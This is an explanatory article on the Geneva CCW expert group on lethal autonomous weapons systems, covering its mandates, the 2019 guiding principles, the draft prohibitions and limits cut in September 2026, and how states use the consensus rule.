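# The Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems

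## The Convention, the Group and the 2019 guiding principles

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems is a forum of states that has met in Geneva since 2017 to work out what rules, if any, should govern weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. In September 2026 it adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement, and that November the parties to the treaty it works under decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). They did not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding.

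Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) have no agreed legal definition. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) gives the common description of them as weapon systems that, once activated, can identify, select and engage (use force against) targets without human intervention. States have disagreed from the start about how much the term covers. Russia argued in 2018 that the Group should deal with future systems that use advanced artificial intelligence and leave aside the highly automated weapons that armies already operate. India suggested in 2019 that the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, should be a key characteristic. Costa Rica and Peru thought this was too narrow.

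Most of the debate is about international humanitarian law (IHL), the treaty and customary rules on how parties to an armed conflict may fight. For example, it requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

### A framework treaty with five protocols

The group's parent treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which was concluded in 1980 and had 128 parties in 2026. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) describes it as a framework that applies two general rules of IHL to specific weapons: the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the ban on weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The Convention itself mostly deals with scope and procedure, and separate protocols contain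 the rules for particular weapons.

Three protocols date from 1980. Protocol I bans weapons that injure mainly by fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, Protocol II restricts mines and booby traps (states tightened it in 1996), and Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons. Protocol IV (1995) bans blinding laser weapons. Protocol V (2003) covers explosive remnants of war, which are unexploded and abandoned munitions that continue to kill people after the fighting stops.

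Under Article 4, a state joining the Convention must accept at least two of its five protocols, and it can accept others later by notifying the UN Secretary-General. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and binds only the states that have consented. A government could therefore help write a protocol on LAWS, insist on weaker wording in return for its agreement, and never join the protocol.

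### From expert meetings to the Group

The subject reached Geneva through the UN's human rights system. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoriums on "lethal autonomous robotics" and for a panel of experts to propose an international framework. According to Blanchard and Goussac, Brazil and France suggested taking the matter to the Convention, and the parties agreed that year to hold an informal meeting of experts. They held three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016.

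The Fifth Review Conference, the periodic meeting at which parties set the Convention's future work, created the Group in December 2016. It allotted the Group ten days in 2017, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), but the only session that year lasted five, from 13 to 17 November. The parties deliberately kept the task broad because, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, three years of informal talks had left states with very different views of the problem, and so of what policy might address it.

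### How the Group works

The Group is called "open-ended" because of its membership, not its duration. Every high contracting party may attend, as may other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. The International Committee of the Red Cross and campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots participate regularly.

Only the parties take decisions, but observers can speak, submit papers and influence the discussions. In 2025, states argued over whether the word "lethal" would leave a loophole for weapons that only injure people or damage objects. The clarifying text that states explored came from a Red Cross suggestion, according to Bruun and colleagues. Campaigners' access is less secure. At the opening of the August 2026 session, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on the understanding that non-governmental participants would not "politicise"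 the work or accuse states, and warned that its agreement would otherwise lapse, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The parties usually give the Group ten days of meetings a year, in two week-long sessions. In 2019 they cut this to seven, and the chair made up the difference with three days of informal meetings. France complained that the informal meetings had no interpretation, which put some delegations at a disadvantage.

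Because the Group has so little formal meeting time, the chair does much of the drafting. After the March 2026 session, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a summary of the discussion as he understood it. On 5 June he issued a new version of the rolling text, a draft he had been revising since 2024, and then consulted the parties on two days and the observers on a third. In July he included the draft in a proposed final report. In August he circulated further wording, telling delegates that it was meant to stimulate discussion and did not revise the draft report. None of these papers committed any state. A chair can choose the starting text and which compromise to try next, but the text becomes the Group's only when the parties adopt it by consensus, meaning without a formal objection.

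An adopted report then goes to the annual Meeting of the High Contracting Parties or, in a review year, to the Review Conference. The parties may endorse its contents, as they did with the guiding principles in 2019, or only "take note" of it, as they did with the 2023 report. They decide separately what the Group should do next. The provisional agenda for November 2026, in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), also lists the Group's report and proposals for additional protocols as separate items. Adopting a report in the Group therefore neither creates a treaty nor starts negotiations on one.

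### Chairs and mandates, 2017 to 2026

The parties to the Convention set the Group's mandate, which defines what it may discuss, for how long, and what it should produce. They rewrote the Group's task four times between 2016 and 2023.

| Years | Chair | Origin of the mandate | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Amandeep Singh Gill, India | Fifth Review Conference, December 2016 | Explore and agree on possible recommendations |
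| 2018 | Amandeep Singh Gill, India | Meeting of the parties, November 2017 | Continue the same task |
| 2019 | Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, North Macedonia | Meeting of the parties, November 2018 | Continue, with seven formal days |
| 2020–21 | Jānis Kārkliņš, Latvia (the parties' choice for 2020); Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, Belgium (2021) | Meeting of the parties, November 2019 | Recommend how to clarify, consider and develop aspects of a "normative and operational framework" |
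| 2022 | Flávio Soares Damico, Brazil | Sixth Review Conference, December 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate possible measures |
| 2023 | Flávio Soares Damico, Brazil | Meeting of the parties, November 2022 | "Intensify" the consideration of proposals |
| 2024–26 | Robert in den Bosch, Netherlands | Meeting of the parties, November 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument and other possible measures |

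States argued at length over small changes of wording. In 2019 the chair and many states wanted to add "development" to "clarification" and "consideration", so that the Group could produce something as well as discuss it. Russia replied that the Group had no right to change its own mandate and that the question should wait for the 2021 Review Conference, but the word was added. Russia was also alone in holding out against giving the Group thirty days over the next two years, citing the Convention's poor finances, and the parties settled on ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021. The Group's resulting task was to explore recommendations on aspects of a framework. The British campaign group Article 36 was unimpressed, and its *Struggling for meaning at the CCW* (2019) covers the task under a heading that ends "what?!".

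The 2023 mandate came closer to requiring a product. Its key words, in the United Nations' *Final report* (2023), are "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Group could agree on elements, the building blocks of a text, without writing the whole text or promising that one would follow. The instrument could be a protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. Above all, the wording left open whether it would be legally binding.

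The same sentence also included "other possible measures", which gave states that wanted no instrument something to work on. The Group was to take existing protocols into account as examples, but those range from an outright ban on blinding lasers to duties to clear unexploded shells, so they offered no single model to follow. The Group was to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", but it used all of 2026 as well. Under the decision, the chair was to come from the Eastern European Group, one of the regional groups that share out UN posts, but the post went to a Dutch diplomat. In August 2026, in den Bosch described the task to delegates as "nothing less, but also nothing more".

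### The eleven guiding principles

The main thing the Group agreed on in its early years was a list of eleven guiding principles. It agreed on ten of them in 2018, under the title "possible guiding principles". In 2019 it dropped "possible" and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, and the parties to the Convention endorsed the list that November. The list is about a page long, and its principles are lettered (a) to (k).

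Under principle (a), international humanitarian law (IHL) continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS. This is existing law, and no state had denied it in the talks, as Richard Moyes points out in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). Article 36 campaigns for new rules and is hostile to the principles, but its points about their text are easy to check. One is that the principles never mention human rights law, which matters most when police or soldiers use weapons outside an armed conflict. The dispute in 2019 was over whether IHL is clear enough to deal with LAWS or whether states need a new framework, and principle (a) does not address it.

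Principle (h) asks states to consider how the new technologies might help uphold compliance with the law. The United States was its main promoter, arguing that more accurate targeting could spare civilians. Moyes objects that commanders can always comply already, since they can call off an attack. That is true, but it does not answer the American argument, which concerns attacks that will go ahead anyway. Moyes does accept a narrower argument, that some technologies pose less risk to civilians than the weapons now in use, but principle (h) does not make that comparison.

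Principles (b), (d) and (i) concern human responsibility. Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States must ensure accountability, partly by operating weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were a person. Much of this follows from existing law, which places duties on states and people. Stating it was still useful, because even some opponents of autonomous weapons had slipped into arguing that machines cannot "apply" the rule on proportionality, as though the rule were addressed to machines.

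A harder problem is that the chain of command can make a commander accountable for a result that the commander may have had little means of foreseeing. This could happen with a weapon that searches a large area for hours and strikes whatever matches a stored profile. The principles set no limit on how unpredictable a weapon's results may be for the commander an army holds accountable.

Principle (c), the 2019 addition, concerns human-machine interaction and comes nearest to the centre of the dispute. Under it, this interaction should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law, and the "quality and extent" of the interaction should depend on factors such as the operational context and the system's capabilities. This goes beyond restating the law, but it is close to circular, because states need as much interaction as the law requires and they disagreed about what the law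 requires. "Operational context" is also vague, since it could mean the circumstances of a single attack or, in Moyes's example, merely the fact that a system will be used at sea.

The neutral vocabulary was deliberate. Most states spoke of "human control", but Australia and the United States disliked the term, and the United States preferred "human judgement", the wording of its own defence department's policy. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that "human control" was removed as a stand-alone phrase from the Group's 2019 report at American insistence, despite criticism from Brazil, Costa Rica and others. Both camps could accept "human-machine interaction" as a heading.

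Principle (e), on weapons reviews, repeats a duty in Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The principle applies "in accordance with States' obligations", so it adds no duty for countries that have not joined the protocol, such as the United States, India and Israel. Austria pointed out in 2019 that these reviews are national procedures, carried out at each state's discretion, and do not produce international standards. A group of scientists that took part in the talks added that functions based on machine learning are hard to review.

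Under principle (g), risk assessments and mitigation measures should be carried out throughout the design, testing and deployment of any weapons system. Moyes thinks this loosely worded principle may be the most useful on the list, because it does not depend on a treaty and could cover harms that build up over many attacks. But it sets no standard for acceptable risk.

**Security and proliferation.** Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorist groups or other new owners will obtain them. Most of this would apply to any modern weapon. Because states need only consider these risks, a state can weigh the risk of proliferation and export the weapon anyway without departing from the principle.

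Under principle (j), neither the talks nor any resulting policy should hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of autonomous technology. Moyes finds it implausible that states would ban sensors and computers by accident, and notes that the ban on blinding lasers had no visible effect on civilian technology. The concern about access is stronger, because a treaty could lead governments to restrict trade in components with both civilian and military uses. Principle (k) describes the Convention as "an appropriate framework" for the subject, and the word "an" left states free to take the issue elsewhere.

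The governments that accepted this list in 2019 disagreed widely about what should follow from it. Many wanted a treaty. France and Germany wanted a political declaration, while Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States saw no need for further legal measures. They could all accept the list because it bans no weapon, creates no new legal duty and is introduced as "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Opponents of a treaty could cite principle (a) as evidence that existing law was sufficient. Supporters could treat (b) and (c) as a first step toward rules on human control, a reading partly supported by the introduction, which presents the list as guidance for continuing work. France and Germany obtained a political declaration of a kind by having the eleven principles attached, unchanged, to a declaration by the Alliance for Multilateralism, a grouping they promoted.

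The Group found it much harder to make the list more detailed. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Group noted in its 2021 report that the principles "may be further developed and elaborated", but delegations could not agree on how to reflect their discussions, and the substance went into a summary by the chair.

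## What the draft rules say and what was cut from them

Many of the governments that want rules on LAWS support what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that no army could use lawfully and limit how armies use all the others. The Red Cross recommended a version of it in 2021, and seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed another in 2022. The Group's 2023 report includes some of the same ideas. Under that report, states must not use systems that are incapable of complying with IHL, and when necessary they should limit a system's targets, duration of use and area of operation.

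The chair, In den Bosch, built his rolling text on the same plan. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists revisions in March, May and September 2025, including two versions of the opening description from successive days. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is a useful baseline because it records what the Group had provisionally agreed before its last year of talks. The chair revised the text once more on 3 September 2026, after the July draft report and the day before the Group adopted its report.

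### What counts as a LAWS

The text begins with a "characterization", a working description that commits states to less than a legal definition would. In December it described a LAWS as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that could identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator in the ...". Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage targets "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

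The words about loss of life come from the long dispute over "lethal". The December text addressed the dispute in a note, under which a system still counted if an army could also use it to injure people or damage objects. The September wording mentions death in the main sentence but requires only that the weapon be capable of causing it. Just before adoption, the chair stated his understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. A weapon that can kill therefore counts even when an army uses it to destroy an empty truck. A weapon that could not kill anyone would not count, but few weapons that can destroy a truck are incapable of killing its driver.

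The chair also said that a system's design purpose and primary function do not affect whether it fits the characterization, and that the Group had considered but not adopted proposals based on them. This affects weapons already in service. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* lists existing defensive systems among the controversial points in the talks. On the chair's reading, a ship's missile defence that can fire automatically would count if it could kill someone, even if its crew rarely used the automatic mode. States that dislike this result can still try to change it, since the characterization does not prejudice future understandings.

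Including "identify" narrows the category, because a weapon has to perform all three tasks without a human. The Red Cross's definition requires only two, selecting a target and applying force to it. A government could argue that its weapon is not a LAWS because the operators had already identified the target when they loaded its description. The December text ruled out part of this argument, because a system still counted as a LAWS even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. The September version has a similar sentence, followed by one on weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". The chair explained this phrase as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves.

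Suppose a commander's staff watch a column of armoured vehicles and send a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to strike, against that column. The staff have chosen a specific group of targets. The chair's own example was a particular formation that personnel had identified, which he distinguished from choosing a category of targets. If the staff instead send the same drone to patrol a valley and hit any air-defence radar it detects, they have chosen only a category, and the drone is a LAWS because it determines which objects belong to that category and which to attack.

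The distinction is sensible, but it fits poorly with the capability test. The same drone may be capable of both missions, and it is not obvious why the mission should matter if the test is about capability. The chair's explanation also set no limit on how large or scattered a "specific group" could be.

The lawyer Aurel Sari raises a different problem in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the change from "functionally integrated" to the looser "operating together". Under the old wording, a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not belong, because the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari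 argues that the new wording might cover sensors and software that are not weapons in themselves, and that states might then have to put them through legal review as if they were.

On 31 August, the chair answered that the new phrase has the same meaning but avoids terms that delegations might understand differently. That answer supports a narrow reading of the phrase. The wording also gives some support, because the combination has to be capable of the attack, and a radar alone is not. But neither makes clear where a combination ends.

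### The first tier: prohibitions

The December text contained four prohibitions, and three of them add little or nothing to IHL.

The main paragraph bans the use of LAWS that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that for any other reason cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The first two bans are decades old, and the last is true by definition. On 3 September the United States, which opposes new legal rules, accepted the substance of this paragraph and asked only to change "which" to "that", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Another paragraph bans attacks on civilians and civilian objects, which IHL already forbids with any weapon.

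The ban on using LAWS whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires adds slightly more to existing law. Additional Protocol I already treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires, but the draft adds "anticipated". Existing law implies this requirement, because a commander who has to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage needs some idea of what the weapon will do. Still, including the word would give lawyers a definite question to ask about a system that behaves differently in a new environment.

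Under the fourth prohibition, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that could not be used lawfully, except for the few they needed for training and countermeasures. This went further, since IHL mostly governs how armies use weapons and has far fewer rules on owning or selling them. The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Germany, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that regretted the deletion. Germany put on record that it still considered the subject part of any future negotiation.

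Without that paragraph, it is hard to name a weapon that the first tier would ban and existing law would allow. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had proposed a rule that would have changed this. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) endorsed the July draft as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, but argued that any treaty would need two more rules.

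One is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any whose stored target profile represents a person. The quoted phrase is close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so the ban would be new law. The Red Cross supports it because soldiers stop being lawful targets when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine would not risk attacking such people. It also expects police forces and armed groups to acquire these weapons once they exist.

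Oddly, the proposed ban would let an army send an autonomous weapon against a tank with three people inside, but not against the infantry walking beside it. The Red Cross can correctly reply that a sensor recognizes a tank more easily than a surrender, but a tank's crew can surrender too.

The other proposal would restrict LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. IHL also allows attacks on objects that are military only because of their location, purpose or current use. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. An autonomous weapon might strike the bus after the troops have left. The December text included a version of this rule, restricting LAWS to "military objects", but it was gone by July. The proposal would constrain armies considerably, because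 they could no longer use such weapons against a bridge or an occupied house, even when attacking it by other means would be lawful.

### The second tier: limits and human control

For all other LAWS, the December text listed measures that states "should" take. States should be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, and for this purpose should limit the types of targets, how long the weapon operates, the area it covers and the number of attacks it can make on its own. The text gave no figures for these limits, so a weapon operating for ten minutes over open sea and one operating for ten days over a province could both satisfy it, provided that the people responsible could adequately foresee the results.

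The draft rules say that a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the operation. States should also be able to deactivate it in time "and/or" build in a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody could deactivate would still meet this standard if it was built to destroy itself.

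Under the draft rules, states should review a weapon's legality and test it in realistic simulations before deployment. They should review it again after any modification that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets. Repeat reviews matter for software because an update can change a weapon's behaviour long after lawyers have approved it. States should also reduce bias in data and "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Operators and commanders should receive training, clear instructions and interfaces they can understand.

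The language on accountability was firmer. States "must" ensure that individuals are accountable for the use of LAWS, partly through a responsible chain of human command, and must have internal procedures to investigate possible violations.

All these measures were ways of achieving what the December text called "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which it described as "needed" to keep the use and effects of LAWS within the law. All states could accept this wording because it does not specify whether the need is legal or practical.

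On one view, the law already requires human control. The rules on distinction and proportionality address the people who plan and decide on attacks, and they cannot apply those rules to an attack they do not control. Using a weapon without enough human control would then be unlawful even if it hit only lawful targets. On the other view, the law requires a result, and human control is a means of reaching it. A state could then choose the degree of control that suits a particular weapon, and could rely more on good sensors or an empty battlefield. Russia took a position close to this a week after the session, calling human control important for compliance but saying that states should decide its forms and methods themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

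IHL contains no general article on human control, which favours the second view. But a commander still needs enough control to make the judgements that the law assigns to commanders, which limits the choice of means. The argument is about how much control is enough, and the Group tried to answer that question with the measures in the second tier.

Small edits could therefore matter a good deal. The final week's draft referred to "control and human judgement", and the University of Nottingham's representative asked for "human" to be restored before "control". The paragraph on factors to consider in exercising judgement now included the phrase "as feasible". Sri Lanka warned that this could turn a legal duty into an operational preference in intense fighting. Stop Killer Robots feared that the whole list of measures now read as optional. The United States wanted several of the measures tied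 expressly to compliance with IHL. Switzerland was willing to look at wording, but replied that the word "should" allowed the text to go beyond existing law where a measure was useful for other reasons.

### The September session

The chair circulated his revised draft on the morning of Thursday 3 September. No delegation was enthusiastic about it, but most of those that spoke could accept it. South Korea said that the Group had already reached its goal. Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it could not accept a weaker text.

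That afternoon the chair took the text paragraph by paragraph, and the United States and Russia still wanted to change much of it. They first argued with each other over whether IHL applies "regardless of the technology used". Russia wanted to restore those words, and the United States objected that some rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, do depend on the technology.

Russia wanted to replace the opening words of the main prohibition, "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use", with "must not be used" at the end of the paragraph. It proposed similar changes to the next two paragraphs and called them stylistic. Norway agreed that the meaning was more or less the same but wanted to keep "prohibited", as did Austria, Cuba, Panama, Peru and Switzerland, because it marked out the first tier clearly. The chair stopped the discussion when he foresaw 41 statements on the same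 point. Russia seems to have got the change it wanted, since by Friday evening Turkey was listing the opening paragraphs of the first tier among those expressed as "must".

Russia also asked to delete the paragraph requiring states to take the rules into account when designing and developing weapons, because it considered the paragraph redundant. Brazil answered that design was the most critical phase for later compliance, and Pakistan said that delegations could accept a little redundancy.

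The United States objected mainly to two other paragraphs. It could not accept the one on reviewing modified weapons, and it preferred to delete the one requiring systems to be predictable, reliable and traceable. The chair had already removed a fourth term, "explainable", that morning. Israel supported the deletion and complained particularly that "traceable" set no clear standard. Turkey wanted only a qualifier, arguing that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a system that learns. Pakistan accepted this point but could not see how a state would hold anyone accountable without being able to trace what a weapon had done. Switzerland asked how an attacker could estimate harm to civilians from a weapon whose effects it could not predict. The Group had about a day left when the United States said that it was willing to work with the concepts if they stayed, but that this would take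 considerably more drafting.

On Friday it was uncertain whether there would be an agreement (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). At a short formal meeting that evening, the chair made a statement on paragraph 25 and Turkey made a long statement of its own. Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that "must" reflected only existing obligations and applied to each state only as far as that state was already bound. For a country outside Additional Protocol I, this limit also covers the paragraph on legal reviews. Turkey added that accepting the text did not mean accepting it as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. Turkey's statement does not bind other states, but the United States had taken a similar position the day before, when it wanted to reserve "must" for current legal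 obligations. After Friday's statements, the chair stopped the clock and sent delegations to another room at 7.30 to finish.

The main source for what happened there is a *Washington Post* article of 26 September, based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. Tan (2026) summarized it for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. According to this account, the United Nations cameras were off and civil society observers had left. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and changes came so quickly that smaller delegations could not keep up. The two countries pushed through the removal of ethical considerations, human review of targets before a strike, and requirements that systems be predictable and reliable. Austria's complaint the following week that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute fits this account,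 though it named no country.

| Provision | December 2025 text | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use only against military objects | Included | Gone by July |
| No manufacture or transfer of unlawful systems | Included | Chair removed it on 3 September |
| Explainability | Absent | Added by July; chair removed it on 3 September |
| Predictability and reliability | Absent | Added by July; gone on the last day |
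| Traceability | Absent | Added by July; probably gone on the last day |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Included | Gone on the last day |
| Human assessment of legal obligations | Included | Probably the "human review" removed on the last day |
| Taking the rules into account in design and development | Included | Probably gone on the last day |

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes the deleted clause on human review as requiring people to review targets selected by AI. The December text had no such rule for individual strikes, and such a rule would fit badly with weapons that by definition attack without human intervention. The text did say that a human should assess the legal obligations, particularly as they concern the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The same subparagraph mentioned ethical considerations, so the two may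 well have been cut together.

Some of the language removed on the last day had been added only recently. The December version did not mention predictability, reliability or traceability, which supporters got into the text in the months that followed. The duties on ethics and design had been in the December version, and Pakistan recalled that the idea behind the design paragraph had been in the text from the start.

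Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. It still identifies three gains in the adopted report: the characterization, the restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law, and the statement that compliance requires human control and judgement.

Several of the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, according to Tan, who cites the *Post*. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days, but it had not published a new version by late September.

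## How the consensus rule works and how states have used it

The late changes of September 2026 were possible because every party had to accept the final text. No article of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) mentions consensus. Under Article 8, states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", so the rule depends on how governments adopted the Convention itself, which they did without a vote. Mathews (2001) explains in *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that the weapons talks ran by consensus from the start, although the larger diplomatic conference where they began could settle its other business by a two-thirds majority.

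The rules of procedure add little. Rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) provides only that the conference takes decisions in accordance with Article 8, which refers back to the procedure used in 1980. Blanchard and Goussac interpret the rules that now apply to the Group in the same way. The Group's own mandate, as reproduced by the United Nations (2025), explicitly requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". Under the 2006 draft, amending the rules also requires a decision of the conference, so a state can use its veto to block an amendment that would remove it.

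Under the consensus rule, a text passes unless a state openly objects, and one objection is enough to block it. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass and record its reservations, as Turkey did in September 2026.

### Where one party can stop the work

A state can easily use the consensus rule to limit meeting time, because the Group cannot meet until the parties agree on dates. This gives the state that wants the fewest days a strong bargaining position. Russia had this advantage in November 2019, when it was the only state still opposing thirty days of meetings over two years.

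States have also used the consensus rule to contest the wording of reports. The GGE on LAWS recorded that its rolling text was subject to the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation could reopen a paragraph it had provisionally accepted months before. The substance of the 2021 talks went into a chair's summary because states disagreed over wording.

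The Sixth Review Conference met that December without an agreed proposal for new rules. Afterwards the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of using consensus to block steps towards a treaty. The campaign is partisan, but its complaint is consistent with the outcome, because the conference gave the Group ten more days to consider proposals and no mandate to negotiate.

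A veto at the same conference over incendiary weapons is easier to document. About twenty countries wanted time to examine Protocol III, and Ireland proposed informal consultations. Russia and Cuba blocked this, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Cuba supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, so the treaty's opponents are not the only states that use the veto.

In 2022 Russia's objections were mostly about procedure. After the November meeting, Acheson (2022) wrote in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* that a single delegation had overridden the priorities of nearly all the others. Acheson works for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will and wants the talks to move faster. The parties nevertheless agreed on dates for the Group's work in 2023.

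The argument then turned to observers. The parties confirm the rules of procedure at the start of each annual meeting, and in both 2023 and 2024 this took up almost the whole first day. Russia wanted to limit each non-governmental group to one informal statement, made after states had finished every substantive item and "only in a nonpoliticized manner" (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Austria replied that delegations could already raise a point of order against a speaker who strayed from the subject. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the authority to reinterpret rules it was only supposed to confirm. The United States also opposed the Russian proposal.

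Russia's position had some basis in the 2006 draft rules, which allow non-governmental organisations to attend public meetings and submit papers, but to speak only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves.

In 2024 the parties had not confirmed the rules after hours of closed consultations, so they held the rest of the three-day meeting informally. This had little effect on the Group, because the 2023 meeting had already given it a mandate until 2026. That meeting had gone through a similar dispute, and Russia had obstructed the proceedings but did not block the most important decision.

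The November 2025 meeting lasted only 31 minutes, but no party vetoed anything in the room. The parties had agreed in advance to replace the usual three days with a short administrative session, and Arthur Kafeero of Uganda became president on that understanding, according to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025). At the meeting they adopted the dates for the Group's 2026 sessions and for the Review Conference. The parties had struggled to find a country willing to take the chair, which Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) connects with efforts in recent years to undermine the Convention. Varella blames earlier procedural fights for a similar difficulty in finding a president for the 2026 Review Conference. Both explanations are plausible, but neither source cites a government that turned down a post for the reason given.

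### What states want, and why

Russia makes the simplest argument against new rules. In 2024 it told the other parties that existing law applies fully to LAWS and does not need adapting. In a May 2023 debate, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations put human control first but said that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different" (quoted in Hiebert, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

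The United States has hardened its position. It voted for a General Assembly resolution on LAWS in 2024 and against the next one in 2025, a shift that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the change of administration. In March 2026 it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will. By September it favoured something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, arguing that IHL already governs the conduct of war. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States had formally approached at least six governments for support. The Pentagon was also revising its own directive on autonomous weapons, which may have made American officials reluctant to accept international wording that resembled the existing directive.

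Russia, India and Turkey supported the American preference for guidelines. India wants the characterization to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because a broader one might include guided missiles. India and Israel have asked whether "human control and judgement" would apply at every stage from design to use. Turkey can accept firm language if it only restates obligations a state already has. Israel has endorsed the American-led political declaration on military AI, which is not legally binding.

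China's position is harder to classify. At the 2024 meeting it nominally sided with a treaty, supporting negotiation of a "concise international legal instrument" based on a common understanding of what defines LAWS. But it has also insisted on keeping the word "lethal", and it abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* argues that China defines unacceptable systems so narrowly that weapons with substantial autonomy could still count as lawful. China could therefore sincerely support a ban while giving up very little.

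Supporters of a treaty agree that IHL applies to these weapons, but they think it leaves too much open. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argue that IHL already implicitly requires human control, while the United States regards such control only as a useful way to comply. A treaty could settle this disagreement for the states that join it, which is the best answer to the objection that it would only repeat existing law. The Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which existing law does not do.

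In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had risen to 76, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Much of the growth came in March 2026, when 26 more countries declared their support, many of them through a statement by the African Group.

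Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, publishes a list of the countries it counts. The 76 states endorsed versions of the text from before the September 2026 cuts, and some have not said that the result should be binding. A larger group of 130 states supports a binding instrument in general. Support was weaker among the 26 countries most active at the March 2026 session, of which 13 wanted a legal instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

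### The case for consensus and its record

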